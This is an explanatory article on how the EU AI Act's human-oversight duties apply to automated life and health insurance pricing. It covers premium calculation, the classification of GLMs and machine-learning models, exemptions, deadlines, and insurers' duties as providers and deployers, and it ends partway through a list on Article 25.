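# Human oversight of automated insurance pricing under the EU AI Act

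## How is an insurance premium calculated, and who decides it?

Automated insurance pricing uses software to calculate what a customer pays for cover. Insurers have priced with statistical models for decades, and many now also use machine learning, in which a computer derives the pricing rules from past data instead of following rules written by a person. Within insurance pricing, the European Union's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) attaches special duties only to AI systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. From 2 December 2027, people must be able to oversee those systems effectively, which means monitoring them in use and stepping in where needed to prevent or reduce harm.

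The Act classifies such systems as high-risk, meaning that they fall into a category of use for which it imposes its main set of duties, including human oversight. The classification depends on a system's use, so building a pricing model carefully does not exempt it.

### The arithmetic of a premium

A premium is the price a customer pays for insurance cover. In its simplest form it has three parts:

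premium = expected claims + expenses + margin

Expected claims are the average amount the insurer expects to pay out on a policy of this kind. One year of term life insurance, for example, pays a fixed sum if the customer dies during the year and nothing otherwise. If the customer has a 0.1% chance of dying and the cover is €200,000, expected claims are 0.001 × €200,000, or €200. The insurer adds €60 for expenses, such as administration and sales commission, and a €20 margin for profit and for years that are worse than expected. The customer therefore pays a premium of €280.

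Among 1,000 customers like this one, the insurer expects one death and one claim of €200,000, which 1,000 payments of €200 cover. An individual premium is hard to check because the customer will cost the insurer either nothing or €200,000, and neither outcome shows that the estimated 0.1% risk of death was wrong. A reviewer can instead check the facts and method behind the estimate, or compare predicted with actual deaths across a large group.

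Premiums differ between customers mostly because their expected claims differ. An applicant with a 0.15% chance of death has expected claims of €300 and, with the same expenses and margin, pays €380. Health insurers face smaller and more frequent claims than life insurers, so their actuaries (specialists in the mathematics of insurance risk) often estimate the number of claims a year and the average cost of a claim separately, then multiply the two. For a life policy that runs for many years, the insurer repeats the calculation for each year, since the chance of death rises with age, and usually spreads the total over equal payments.

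### One online quote, step by step

Suppose a 40-year-old woman applies for the €200,000 policy on an insurer's website. She enters her age, height, weight, smoking habits, medical history and the amount of cover she wants.

The insurer may then add outside data, such as statistics about her postcode. It could also draw on wearable devices, health apps, shopping records and online activity. A Polish news article, Dziennik.pl's *AI wyliczy składkę za polisę. Nie każdy algorytm ubezpieczyciela jest wysokiego ryzyka*, warns that such harmless-looking data can reveal or predict a person's health, and that being able to obtain it does not give an insurer the right to use it in pricing. Few insurers made extensive use of such data when EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, surveyed 209 of them in 2023. Only 7% offered a health product linked to connected devices, according to EIOPA's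 *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (2024), and some insurers with device-linked products said they used the readings to advise customers and not to set prices.

Next, a statistical or machine-learning model, called the pricing model, uses facts about an applicant to calculate an expected cost and then a premium. For this applicant, it estimates a 0.1% chance of death, which gives €200 of expected claims and a premium of €280.

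The insurer may decide to charge a different price. It might cut the margin to €10 where rivals are cheaper, giving a quote of €270, or raise it to €50 for a renewing customer who seems unlikely to leave, giving €310. The customer's chance of dying is the same in both cases. In the survey, 51 insurers told EIOPA that they used AI to estimate which customers were likely to cancel or shop around. Supervisors watch this commercial adjustment closely. *EIOPA's Third IDD Report* (Lehtmets, 2026), a newsletter summary of EIOPA's latest review of insurance sales, notes that the Dutch regulator found higher profit margins on loyal customers than on newer ones at almost half of non-life insurers. The German regulator saw similar patterns, with price differences that went beyond the actuarial calculation.

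The insurer applies its underwriting rules last. Underwriting means deciding whether to insure someone, and on what terms. Insurers write rules for many of these decisions in advance. For example, an insurer may accept anyone below a certain age and amount of cover who reports no serious illness, refuse applicants with certain diagnoses, and send the cases in between to a person, which is called a referral. Our applicant reports nothing unusual, so she sees a price of €280 on her screen, and no employee has looked at her application. If she had reported a heart condition, an underwriter might have asked for a medical report and set the terms by hand.

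Life insurance is rarely sold this way from start to finish. In EIOPA's survey, digital channels brought in on average 9% of life premiums, compared with 19% in non-life insurance. Lehtmets notes that complex products, especially life insurance, still depend on face-to-face advice. However, the adviser does not necessarily set the price, and may simply enter the customer's answers into the same system and read out the result.

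### Regression models and machine learning

The standard tool for estimating expected claims is the generalised linear model, or GLM. Insurers have used GLMs since the 1980s, according to an EIOPA letter summarised in MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026). A GLM starts from a base level of risk and adjusts it by a fixed factor for each characteristic of the customer. The German Association of Actuaries, in *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026), gives a worked example with invented data. It comes from motor insurance, which is outside the Act's high-risk category, but the mathematics carries over to life and health:

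log(expected claims per year) = −3.50 − 0.025 × age + 0.000045 × annual mileage + 0.180 × regional class + 0.140 × type class

Regional class and type class are scores for where the customer lives and which car the customer drives. For a 40-year-old driver with an annual mileage of 10,000, in regional class 4 and type class 5, the right-hand side of the equation adds up to −2.63. Undoing the logarithm gives about 0.072 claims a year, or roughly seven for every hundred such drivers. Because the model works with logarithms, each addition on the right multiplies the result. For any driver, one step up in regional class raises expected claims by about 20%, and ten more years of age lower them by about 22%. Anyone with the equation and a calculator can reproduce a result and see how each characteristic affected it.

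This simplicity is limiting, because a basic GLM contains only the effects that somebody put into it. If high mileage is more dangerous for young drivers than for old ones, the model will miss this unless an actuary suspects it and adds a term for the combination. An actuary also has to add terms for a risk that falls until middle age and then climbs. A generalised additive model, or GAM, can capture that second pattern because it fits a smooth curve to each characteristic instead of a straight line.

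Machine-learning models look for such patterns without a person naming them first. EIOPA's *From "Traditional AI" to "Generative AI"* (2025) explains that most AI in European insurance has been supervised, meaning that developers train an algorithm on past cases with known outcomes, and it then produces predictions or scores for new ones. One common type builds decision trees, which split customers repeatedly (over 45 or under, smoker or not) until the customers in each group have similar risks. Boosting adds together many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A neural network passes the customer's data through layers of weighted sums, and it has far more parameters than the five in the motor example.

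The German Association of Actuaries ran a neural network on the same invented data. In places, expected claims rose and fell for no evident reason, and nobody could read the influence of a single characteristic from the equation. The association wants EU law to regulate GLMs less strictly than neural networks, so it had reason to pick a clear-cut example of each. A working GLM with hundreds of rating factors and combinations is also hard to understand. Still, the difference between the two kinds of model affects what a reviewer can find out about a price.

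Insurers often use the two families together. EIOPA found that some run a machine-learning model as a challenger, either to benchmark the established model or to help choose what goes into the next version. In *Bridging transparency and predictive power*, Fan, Luteijn and Tam tested hybrids on a large life insurance dataset, including a GLM that uses findings from XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program. The aim is to catch patterns that an ordinary GLM misses while keeping an equation that people can read.

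### Where people decide

No one intervened when the €280 quote was calculated, but people had shaped it at several earlier points. They chose the data and the rating factors, which are the characteristics allowed to influence the price. According to the German Association of Actuaries, experts from the actuarial function, product development, underwriting and insurance medicine specify the whole equation for a conventional model. They also make every update, for instance when medical knowledge advances or the mix of customers changes. Between updates, the model runs unattended. With machine learning, people still choose the data, the algorithm and its settings, but training determines much of what an actuary would otherwise have specified.

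Someone then has to approve the model. Most insurers in EIOPA's survey said that management and the executive board were heavily involved in the final approval of high-impact uses of AI. Managers and underwriters also set limits, such as the largest increase the system may apply or the amount of cover above which a case must go to a person.

Only two of the usual decision points, referrals and complaints, concern a particular customer. In a referral, an underwriter reviews the case before the insurer makes an offer. A complaint comes afterwards, and only if the customer suspects that something is wrong. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), which interprets existing insurance law for AI systems outside the high-risk category, says customers should have a way to seek redress and that an insurer's ordinary complaints procedure will normally be enough.

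Deciding a premium can mean two different things. One is deciding what a single person pays. Suppose the insurer's records wrongly list our applicant as a smoker, so the model doubles her estimated chance of death to 0.2% and her quote rises from €280 to €480. An underwriter who spots the mistake can bring her quote back to €280 without changing anyone else's price.

Now suppose that the data behind the model overstate deaths in one region by a tenth. Each such customer there has expected claims of €220 instead of €200 and pays €300, which is €20 too much. A premium of €300 looks normal, so an underwriter could review all of these quotes without objecting to any. If the region has 50,000 such customers, together they overpay by €1 million a year. Correcting this requires a decision about the rules that produce all premiums, and the person best placed to make it is an actuary who compares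 predicted with actual deaths. However, that actuary would probably never notice the one applicant wrongly recorded as a smoker.

An insurer therefore needs people at both levels, but automation has left fewer of them at the individual level. In its consumer trends work, EIOPA (2025) reported that AI tools can take too little account of a consumer's specific circumstances and make pricing and underwriting too standardised. It also reported that these tools sometimes help to cut costs and make people easier to insure.

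### How many insurers use AI

The most recent EIOPA figures for AI of all kinds come from its 2023 survey and describe 2022. Half of the insurers that responded used AI in non-life insurance and 24% used it in life insurance. A further 30% in non-life and 39% in life expected to start within three years. If they all did, about 80% of non-life and 63% of life insurers were using AI by the end of 2025. EIOPA's *Scaling AI in insurance* (2025) still quoted the original figures in September of that year. The survey report gives no separate percentage for health insurance. The nearest figure comes from an EIOPA review of motor and health insurance in 2019, which found that 31% of firms were already using AI.

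Of the 209 insurers, 71 (about a third) reported using AI in pricing and 62 in underwriting. EIOPA cautions that some of them may have counted uses they were only planning. The totals also depend on how AI is defined, and under a narrow definition fewer than 71 insurers were using it in pricing. The most common techniques in the survey were simpler ones, tree-based models and "advanced regressions". EIOPA has since pressed for GLMs and GAMs to fall outside the high-risk category, most recently in its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026).

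Generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, has spread faster. EIOPA (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers now use it, though most are still at the proof-of-concept stage. Insurers mainly use these tools for back-office work, such as extracting data from medical reports and assisting underwriters. The tools can affect a premium without calculating it, because a misread diagnosis becomes a wrong input to the pricing model.

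### Provider and deployer

The AI Act assigns different duties to the providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. If a software company sells a life insurer a finished pricing system, the software company is the provider and the insurer is the deployer.

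An insurer that builds its own pricing model and uses it is both the provider and the deployer, because under the Act putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. This is probably the usual case, since insurers had developed 66% of the AI uses in EIOPA's survey in-house, and the share was highest in pricing and underwriting. Such an insurer has to design the system so that people can oversee it and assign people to do so.

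## Which premiums fall under the AI Act's oversight duty?

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make an AI system high-risk, in eight areas that include employment, law enforcement and essential services. Point 5(c) covers AI systems intended for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" (people, not companies) in life and health insurance. According to Recital 58 in the Act's preamble, these systems are listed because they can greatly affect a person's livelihood and, if badly designed or used, can lead to financial exclusion and discrimination.

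The European Commission left insurance out of its 2021 proposal for the Act. During the negotiations, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, while the European Parliament proposed wording about eligibility for cover. The final text follows the Council's version.

The relevant provision is only one line long, so most of the available detail comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and the compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The Commission appears not to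 have adopted it by early December, so the details below could still change.

### Assessing a risk and setting a price

The European Commission defines risk assessment as evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, refuse or cancel cover, and on what terms. The terms include exclusions, policy limits and deductibles (the part of a claim that the customer pays). Pricing means the methods and criteria that determine the premium. Although the Act joins the two with "and", the Commission reads point 5(c) as covering a system that does either. A system that only accepts or rejects applicants is therefore high-risk even if the insurer charges everyone it accepts the same price. This reading is sensible because a refusal can hurt an applicant more than a high premium.

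An insurer also cannot avoid the rule by pricing customers in groups. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system predicts the yearly medical costs of a risk group, adds expenses and a profit margin, and produces the premium that each member pays. However, the Commission excludes systems for designing life insurance products, including those that recommend features or pricing models for a type of customer, because they do not evaluate an individual's risk. For example, a model that suggests a tariff for non-smokers in their forties is a design tool, but it presumably becomes a pricing system once the insurer charges those customers that tariff.

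Several models can also contribute to a single premium, as they did for the €280 life insurance quote. The European Commission would treat linked AI systems as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, so that nobody can avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. For example, the commercial adjustment that raised a renewing customer's premium to €310 came from a model that estimates which customers are likely to leave. That model may use no health data, but it helps determine the premium, so it probably falls within the high-risk system.

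Systems meant only for assessing companies fall outside. Sole traders and other self-employed people count as natural persons.

### Which insurance products count

The European Commission defines life and health insurance using categories from Solvency II, the main EU law on insurers' finances and governance. Life insurance includes the classes that Solvency II lists as life. Health insurance includes accident and sickness cover, which Solvency II formally lists as non-life. The accident class includes industrial injuries and occupational diseases. Point 5(c) does not cover motor, home and the other non-life classes, although general insurance law still governs them.

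The oversight duty covers some less obvious products. Private long-term care insurance counts as health insurance, as does private health cover in a country with universal public care, where it may only pay for extra treatment options. Credit life insurance, which pays off a mortgage or car loan if the borrower dies, counts as life insurance even though its purpose is to protect a loan. A health insurer set up under public law must follow the same rule as a private company.

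Insurance-based investment products, whose value depends at least partly on financial markets, are excluded. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the categories borrowed from Solvency II, because its life classes include policies linked to investment funds. Many such policies also pay a sum on death, and an insurer may price that part using the customer's age and health. The Commission does not explain how to treat the death benefit.

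*EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarises the response of the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE), which wants the Commission to look at the substance of the risk rather than a product's legal form. This could matter for a motor policy that includes accident cover for the driver, because the policy combines one risk that the draft covers with several that it does not.

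Personal pensions are the most contested inclusion. The Commission includes them insofar as they can significantly affect a person's livelihood in old age. PensionsEurope (2026), an association of pension fund bodies, wants the reference to pensions deleted. Point 5(c) names life and health insurance but not pensions, and the association argues that guidance cannot add to what the legislators wrote. It also objects that "significant impact" gives pension providers no clear boundary. It says that if pensions carry similar risks, the EU should use the Act's own procedure for amending the list.

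The objection is strong for a pension that involves no insurance but weaker for one that an insurer sells as an annuity (a contract that pays an income for life), because Solvency II already treats annuities as life insurance. An insurer pricing an annuity estimates how long the customer will live, much as it does for a life policy.

### Claims, fraud and capital

A health insurer might use AI to assess whether a claim is valid and how much to pay. The European Commission says point 5(c) does not cover these systems, though it accepts that they can affect what a customer gets from the policy. The Act could therefore protect a customer when the insurer calculates the premium but not when it turns down a claim.

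Point 5(c) has no exception for fraud detection, unlike the neighbouring point 5(b) on credit scoring, which exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A pricing system that also has a fraud-detection feature stays high-risk as a whole, but a separate system that only looks for fraud falls outside point 5(c).

The same approach applies to capital, the money an insurer must hold in reserve against bad years. A pricing system remains high-risk if the insurer also uses it to calculate capital. A separate capital model falls outside the high-risk category, even if it uses the pricing system's results. Whether an insurer has one system or two must be decided case by case, based on the software, its objectives, its inputs and outputs, and its connections to other systems.

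### Does a simple formula count as AI?

The oversight duty applies only if the pricing software is an AI system. The Act defines this as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment, but it does not have to. A neural network that sets premiums clearly qualifies. The dispute is about generalised linear models (GLMs), which are the traditional pricing equations, and generalised additive models (GAMs), which extend GLMs with smooth curves.

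In separate 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI, the Commission excluded some long-established regression methods. Actuaries disagree about how far the exclusion reaches. The AAE (2026) reads it as covering GLMs, arguing that they do not go beyond basic data processing. A few months earlier, the AAE (2025) had been less sure and suggested that it might help to confirm that GLMs were outside the definition. The German Association of Actuaries (DAV, 2026) finds considerable room for interpretation even for linear and logistic regression.

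Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of characteristics, and logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no event in a similar way. Both are special cases of the GLM, which is itself a special case of the GAM, as DAV points out. The motor insurance equation in the previous section is neither linear nor logistic regression, because it predicts the logarithm of expected claims, but it is no harder to read. A legal line between them would be hard to justify, yet if the exclusion extends to every related model, it is not obvious where it should stop. Some insurers may also use a GLM whose terms come from a boosted-tree program, like the hybrids that Fan and colleagues tested.

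The draft on high-risk systems added to the confusion. The European Commission's main life insurance example there is an AI system that processes an applicant's age, health, family history, habits and occupation and relies on mortality tables, which list the probability of death at each age. Actuaries have used such tables for centuries, and looking up a number in one involves no inference. Because the example starts from "an AI system", it assumes that some part of the software meets the definition, so it does not quite contradict the guidelines on the definition. But the Commission does not identify that part, and an insurer that combines a table with a few fixed rules cannot tell from the example whether its software is covered.

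There are two ways to exempt simple models from the oversight duty, with different effects. If a GLM is not an AI system, none of the Act's rules for AI systems apply to it. According to Hadjistyllis, the AAE asked for this in July and wanted the Commission to name GLMs, GAMs, mortality tables and Cox models, which estimate how a characteristic such as smoking changes the rate of death over time. The second way is to keep a GLM as an AI system but place it outside the high-risk class. EIOPA took this approach in its *Letter to EU institutions on AI Act and EU Insurance legislation* (2026), asking the legislators to exclude GLMs and GAMs that insurers use under human supervision for life and health pricing. The legislators were amending the Act at the time but left Annex III unchanged. On 10 July, two days after they signed the amendments, EIOPA took the request to the Commission.

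The case for excluding GLMs rests on how they work. EIOPA argues that they are not autonomous, MLex reported. The AAE adds that people must calibrate the models and make any material changes, and that actuaries can understand and challenge the results with established statistical methods. It also warns that a broad classification would draw supervisors' attention away from newer and less familiar systems.

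These are good reasons to expect fewer hidden errors from a GLM than from a neural network, but they do not show that its errors do less harm. A GLM that overestimates deaths in one region overcharges customers there by as much as a neural network with the same fault. The autonomy argument is also weaker than it looks, because a GLM can issue online quotes without human involvement. In an earlier consultation, AAE itself accepted that such models might belong in the high-risk class if they had direct and significant effects on people's rights without human review. An automatically issued life insurance premium could meet that description. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, an insurer that treats its GLM as outside the Act is taking a legal risk.

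### Why adding a reviewer does not help

Suppose an insurer has an underwriter confirm every quote before the customer sees it. The pricing system is still high-risk. According to the European Commission, classification depends on what a system is for, and a reviewer does not change that. Human oversight is something the Act demands of high-risk systems, so an insurer cannot supply it and then claim that the system is no longer high-risk. (The AAE's separate request, that an actuary's approval should count as oversight, concerns how to comply.)

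Human involvement can matter in one limited way. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a system that appears in Annex III if the system only does one of four things. The insurance examples here are illustrations:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming applications by product.
- It improves the result of a finished human activity, such as rewording an underwriter's decision letter without changing the decision.
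- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them. It might flag cases in which underwriters treated similar applicants differently.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the relevant page of the underwriting manual.

A person's role can help show that the system performs only a procedural or preparatory task. The provider makes this assessment, but the European Commission wants it to interpret the conditions narrowly. A system that scores or ranks applicants does more than a procedural task, and one that recommends a decision on a particular case does more than prepare for that decision. A pricing model will usually fail these conditions because its output is the premium or the main input to it.

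Profiling rules out most of the remaining exemptions. A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, behaviour or economic situation. Grouping customers by age and sex is not necessarily profiling, but a life insurance model evaluates customers when it uses their age and sex to predict when they will die. Hadjistyllis notes that the AAE has asked for practical guidance on how the exemptions and profiling fit together in individual pricing.

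The profiling rule can also apply to a system that profiles only employees. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that checks recruitment decisions for inconsistencies loses the exemption because it profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics. A tool that profiled underwriters in the same way would presumably lose it too.

The hardest tools to classify are those that feed a pricing model. The European Commission denies the exemption for narrow procedural tasks to a component that feeds outputs that materially influence an individual case. Software that extracts diagnoses from medical reports seems to fit the exemption, since the Act's preamble lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task. But if the diagnoses go straight into the premium calculation, the insurer should probably treat the software as part of the high-risk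 system. The exemption is much easier to defend when the software only files the report for an underwriter to read.

### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after its publication in the EU's Official Journal. The new date is fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension if the standards are late again.

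Many existing pricing systems will be exempt from the rules even then. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. The final text of the amendment ties this cut-off to the new start date, which for insurers is 2 December 2027. The European Commission's May draft still gave the old cut-off of 2 August 2026.

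The exemption applies to a type and model of system, not to each copy, as the European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble to the amendment. If a software company lawfully sells a pricing system to one life insurer in November 2027, it can keep selling that system to others in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change, which could affect some public health insurers.

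How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. For banks' credit models, the European Commission points to an existing legal definition of material change, but it offers no equivalent for insurance pricing. Replacing a GLM with a neural network would very likely count as significant. Re-estimating the same equation each year with new claims data probably would not, though an insurer that also adds rating factors and data sources will find it harder to argue that the change is insignificant. The rule gives insurers a reason to launch new models before December 2027 and avoid changing them afterwards, which may keep some outdated models in use.

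The table applies the Act and the draft guidelines to six systems that an insurer might first put into service after 2 December 2027.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A boosted-tree model that sets individual life insurance premiums, with an underwriter confirming each one | Yes | It prices life insurance for natural persons, and the underwriter's role does not change its purpose. |
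| A neural network that accepts or rejects applicants for private long-term care insurance but does not set the price | Yes | Long-term care counts as health insurance, and risk assessment is enough without pricing. |
| A GLM that calculates individual health insurance premiums | Disputed | The use is on the list, but it is unclear whether a GLM is an AI system. |
| A neural network that sets motor insurance premiums | No | Point 5(c) covers only life and health insurance. |
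| An AI system that only checks whether health insurance claims are valid | No | Claims management is neither risk assessment nor pricing. |
| An AI tool that sorts life insurance applications by product and does not evaluate the applicants | Probably not | Sorting is a narrow procedural task, provided that the result does not influence the decision or the premium. |

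## What do the AI Act's oversight rules require of insurers?

Most of the AI Act's oversight duty is in Articles 14 and 26. Article 14 lists what people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to do, and requires the provider to build the system so that they can do it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign suitable people to oversee the system. Both articles cover every kind of high-risk system, from recruitment software to border control, and neither mentions premiums, so insurers have to work out what the wording means for a pricing model.

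### Designing a pricing model for oversight

The current text of Article 14, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, has five paragraphs. The first requires the provider to design the system, including its screens and other tools, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Testing a pricing model thoroughly before launch is therefore not enough. A model that sent a price of €280 to the website and stored nothing else would probably fail this requirement, because nobody could later tell which facts had produced the price or notice that prices in one region were too high.

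Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This aim does not include protecting the insurer's profits. For customers, the rights most likely to be at stake are non-discrimination and the protection of personal data. It can be hard to tell when a pricing error affects these rights. Overcharging one region by €20 a year, as in the earlier example, is not obviously a fundamental rights problem, but it could become one if most people there belonged to the same ethnic minority. An overseer therefore needs to know which customers are being overcharged as well as by how much.

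The aim also covers misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, an insurance adviser might try different answers about smoking until the price falls, which could leave the customer with a policy that does not pay out. Paragraph 2 treats oversight as especially important for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. An insurer therefore can't use an underwriter's checks to excuse a badly tested model.

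Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A model that issues health insurance quotes on its own needs stronger measures than one that suggests premiums to an experienced underwriter. The provider must identify the measures before launch, and can build them into the system, leave them to the deployer, or do both. A built-in measure might block quotes for applicants older than anyone in the training data, while the deployer might have to compare premiums across regions every month.

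### The five abilities

Paragraph 4, the most specific part of Article 14, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that enables its overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results. For a pricing model, this is partly a statistical problem. In the overcharged region, the model predicts 55 deaths a year among 50,000 customers when the true average is 50. The actual number varies by about seven a year by chance, so one year of claims would not reveal the error. It would take about eight years for the accumulated gap to reach twice the size of the chance variation. An overseer could find the error sooner by comparing the model's predictions with national death statistics, if the system reports those predictions by region.

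Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The Act emphasizes this for systems that make recommendations to a human decision-maker, as when an underwriter sees a suggested premium of €480 before reading the application. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a note from a German engineering association, lists preventing automation bias as a requirement, but Article 14 refers only to awareness. Paragraph 1 still requires the oversight to be effective, so a provider would have a weak argument that an on-screen warning is enough if underwriters go on accepting nearly every suggestion.

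To interpret the €480 premium correctly, the overseer has to see that it results from a record listing the applicant as a smoker. With a GLM, the equation shows this. With a neural network, the overseer needs a separate tool that estimates how much each fact contributed, and paragraph 4 refers to the interpretation tools available. The overseer also needs to know whether a price includes a commercial adjustment. Otherwise, they might think a renewal quote of €310 means the customer's health has worsened, when the insurer has only raised its margin.

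Overseers who can interpret a premium also need the power to change it. Paragraph 4 requires that they be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In this case, an override would replace the system's €480 premium with one of €280. Underwriting software that accepts only the model's figure would not allow this. The word "reverse" suggests that overseers should also be able to change a premium the customer has already paid, which would mean correcting the policy and refunding the difference.

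The last ability is to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, for instance with a stop button. The safe state for a pricing model is not obvious, because switching the model off prevents further wrong quotes but also leaves applicants unable to buy cover and existing customers without a renewal price. An insurer would usually need a fallback tariff, a simpler, approved set of prices for use when the model is off.

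Paragraph 5 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a result before the deployer acts on it. This rule covers only remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises a face in a crowd, so it does not apply to insurance pricing.

### What the insurer must do as deployer

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an insurer that is a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. The Act does not define these terms. For an underwriter who handles referrals, competence presumably includes enough medical and insurance knowledge to recognise an implausible premium, and authority includes permission to change it. Support would include enough time and access to the full application. Few people have the skills to oversee both individual prices and the model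 behind them, so many insurers will need to assign an actuary as well.

The insurer must also follow the provider's instructions for use, but it can decide how to organise its own staff. If the instructions limit a life insurance model to applicants under 65, the insurer cannot use it to price a policy for a 70-year-old.

The insurer must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Using outdated postcode statistics could breach this rule. The false smoking record is a different problem, because one wrong entry does not make a dataset unrepresentative. Data protection law separately requires personal data to be accurate, but an overseer may still have to notice the mistake.

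Once the system is running, the insurer must monitor it. If the insurer has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must report serious incidents immediately. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of a serious incident, which includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A pricing model that unlawfully discriminates could therefore cause a serious incident even if nobody is injured.

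Financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with EU financial services rules on internal governance, if they are subject to such rules. Insurers are subject to them under Solvency II, so they can monitor their pricing models through their existing committees and risk reports instead of setting up a separate system.

This relief covers monitoring but not the duty to assign competent overseers, which is in a different paragraph. It is less clear whether the relief also covers the duties to suspend a risky system and notify the authorities, because those duties appear in the same subparagraph as monitoring. It is safer to assume that it doesn't, since an internal risk report neither stops the system nor informs anyone outside the company.

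The insurer must also tell customers if a high-risk AI system makes decisions about them or helps to make those decisions. A notice in the online application would probably be enough. Article 26 does not require the notice to explain how the system calculated the premium.

### The impact assessment

Most private companies do not have to assess how a high-risk AI system will affect fundamental rights unless they provide public services. Deployers of life and health insurance pricing systems do, because Article 27 names them specifically. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the insurer must complete the assessment before it first uses the system. It has to describe:

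- the process in which it will use the system, and how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people whom the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them;
- how it will carry out the human oversight measures in the provider's instructions;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaints arrangements.

The insurer must send the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and update the assessment when the facts change. In similar cases, it may reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one done by the AI system's provider. If the insurer's data protection impact assessment already meets some of the requirements, the new assessment only has to complement it.

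Article 27 requires insurers to document their oversight arrangements, but not to prove that they work. An insurer could truthfully report that two underwriters review all referrals without knowing whether either underwriter has ever caught an error. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), published by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

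The European Commission is preparing a standard questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, dated 16 November 2026, invites comments on a draft until 15 January 2027. The Commission also asked for deployers willing to try the draft on one of their own systems. Insurers will have to use the template once it is final.

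### AI literacy

Article 4 concerns the AI literacy of staff and applies to all AI systems, including those used to price motor insurance. Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to do their best to ensure sufficient literacy. They now have to take measures that support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. In the preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators explain that the stricter duty did not suit every company and placed an extra burden on smaller ones in particular.

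Legal 500 describes the new duty in Article 4 as one of means rather than result, but Article 26 still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence and training. An insurer that sends its underwriters on a course may satisfy Article 4, but it does not satisfy Article 26 if they still cannot interpret a premium.

### Building a model or buying one

An insurer that builds its own pricing model has all of these duties. Its modelling team has to identify the oversight measures, build the necessary screens and write instructions for the underwriters and actuaries who will oversee the model. Under Article 13, the instructions must cover the model's expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. Instructions are useful even between colleagues, because the people who built a model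 usually know its weaknesses better than those who oversee it.

Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that an insurer complying with the governance rules in financial services law also satisfies most of the provider's duty to run a quality management system. The insurer must still follow the AI Act's own rules on risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents.

If the insurer buys the model, the vendor is responsible for the design and the instructions. The insurer may be unable to add a missing override function, so it should check for one before signing the contract. The insurer also keeps its own duties as deployer. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner's article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that deployers often dismiss these duties as "the vendor's job".

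An insurer can be a deployer even if the model runs on the vendor's computers. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidelines on the Act's transparency rules treat a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control over it.

An insurer can even become the provider of a system that it bought. Under Article 25, this happens if the insurer does any of the following:

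- It puts its own name or trademark on the high-risk system.
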